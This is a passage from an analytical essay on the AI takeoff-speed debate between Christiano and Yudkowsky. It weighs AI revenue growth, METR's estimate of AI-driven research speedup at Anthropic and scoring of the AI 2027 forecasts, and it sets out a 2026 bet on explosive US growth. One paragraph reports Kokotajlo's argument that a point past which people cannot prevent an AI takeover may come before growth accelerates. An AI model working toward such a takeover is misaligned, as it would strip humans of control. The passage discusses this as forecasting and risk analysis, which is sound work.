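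By Christiano's calculation, takeoff is only just slow if AI output triples each year, and fast if it grows tenfold. The same calculation for rates in between, with human output growing 3 percent a year, puts the dividing line at a little over threefold. AI revenue rose from about $2 billion a year at the end of 2023, nearly all of it OpenAI's, to $100 billion in July 2026, multiplying by about four and a half each year. If that pace continued until AI made up much of the economy, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, even though revenue had followed a smooth curve.

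Growth rates usually fall as an industry gets large, which would push the outcome back towards a slow takeoff, and revenue is only a rough stand-in for what AI produces. Still, Max H told the commenter that the revenue figures seemed to make a fast takeoff more likely. The figures can therefore support Christiano's view of how much AI would earn and how smoothly its revenue would grow, while supporting Yudkowsky's view of which doubling comes first.

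The newest evidence is about the speed of research, and it is the closest to what Habryka said the debate was always about. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, November 2026). It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative from publication, so outsiders can't check how firm the estimate is.

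A doubling of speed is consistent with both sides' views. Christiano had said progress would speed up in stages as AI took over the work of improving AI, and a factor of two is a modest first stage. Habryka had said research would accelerate while the economy lagged behind, and the world economy is still growing at 3 percent. The next few estimates should be more informative than this one. If the speedup grows from two times to three and then to five over several years, while AI's effects spread through other industries, that would look like Christiano's account. If it grows from two times to 20 within a year, while the world economy still grows at 3 percent, that would look like Yudkowsky's.

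Gradualists also point to the steady rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University's Stern School of Business, thinks METR's original graph of this trend contains too many compounding errors to support meaningful conclusions. Errors in timing the human workers could distort the measured task lengths, but it is harder to see how they alone would create a steady upward trend.

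The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, contrasts with the silence that Turner complained about. It predicted that AI would abruptly speed up AI research, and it gave dated forecasts for the years before that, so people could score it. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that by about the middle of 2026, the revenue of leading AI companies was at 80 percent of the predicted level, but the boost that AI gave to research was at only 17 percent. This pattern is roughly the reverse of what Habryka's account would suggest. METR's later estimate may mean that the research boost has begun to catch up.

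Kokotajlo has long thought that world output is the wrong thing to watch. He argues that the point after which people can no longer prevent a takeover will probably come well before growth accelerates, so a test based on output would miss the event that matters. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, complains that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts with several competing definitions, including Christiano's. The present record supports them both to some extent. Research is speeding up and revenue is multiplying while output grows as usual, so which side is winning depends on which of the three one measures.

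### A bet with complete terms

In August 2026 five people bet on one of these quantities. The question was whether AI would produce explosive growth in the United States by the end of 2033. They agreed on terms in two days on the social network X, and those terms were far more exact than any that Christiano and Yudkowsky reached.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet at odds of four to one, which are fair to someone who puts the chance of explosive growth at 20 percent. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on explosive growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of the other two.

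The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real output per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded in any quarter at least a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, recovery from a recession alone doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 in a recession and returned to 98 a year later, it would have grown 15.3 percent, but the fast-growth side would not win until output per person reached 115.

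They also dealt in advance with most of the ways in which such a bet can go wrong:

- The figures come from a named official series published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. If the bureau ever counts AIs as part of the population, the bet still uses the number of human beings.
- The bet settles as soon as a release shows a qualifying quarter. If the figure is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they wait for the bureau's third estimate of that quarter. Later revisions don't reopen the bet.
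- Payments rise with consumer prices. If MacAskill wins, Moll sends the money to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks.
- A neutral arbiter decides disputes, for instance if the bureau stops publishing the series. They have not yet chosen the arbiter, and they rely on reputation to make people pay.

The 2026 bettors used a published number and a date, which avoided both the personal judgements that Christiano's 2021 offer on growth required and the loose wording of the Olympiad forecast.

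But their bet would not decide between Christiano and Yudkowsky. The fast-growth side would win in a slow takeoff that came in time, because a four-year doubling of American output would almost certainly include a qualifying quarter. It would also win in a fast takeoff if statisticians were still publishing output figures a few months later, but if everyone died first, the bet could not be settled. If powerful AI arrived after 2033, Moll and Ho would win whether takeoff was slow or fast. To test takeoff speed, the bettors would need a second question about the same series, such as whether output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within one year.

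The bet also reveals less about its parties' beliefs than the Olympiad forecast did, because MacAskill and Moll did not state their probabilities as Christiano and Yudkowsky had. The 2026 bet did have more clearly defined conditions. Accepting odds of four to one shows only that MacAskill's probability was above about 20 percent and Moll's was below it. Even that is slightly uncertain, because a prize is worth less to someone who collects it after a year of 15 percent growth has made people richer. If MacAskill believed 50 percent and Moll 2 percent, a qualifying quarter would favour MacAskill by 25 to one. If they believed 21 and 19 percent, it would favour him by only about 1.1 to one.
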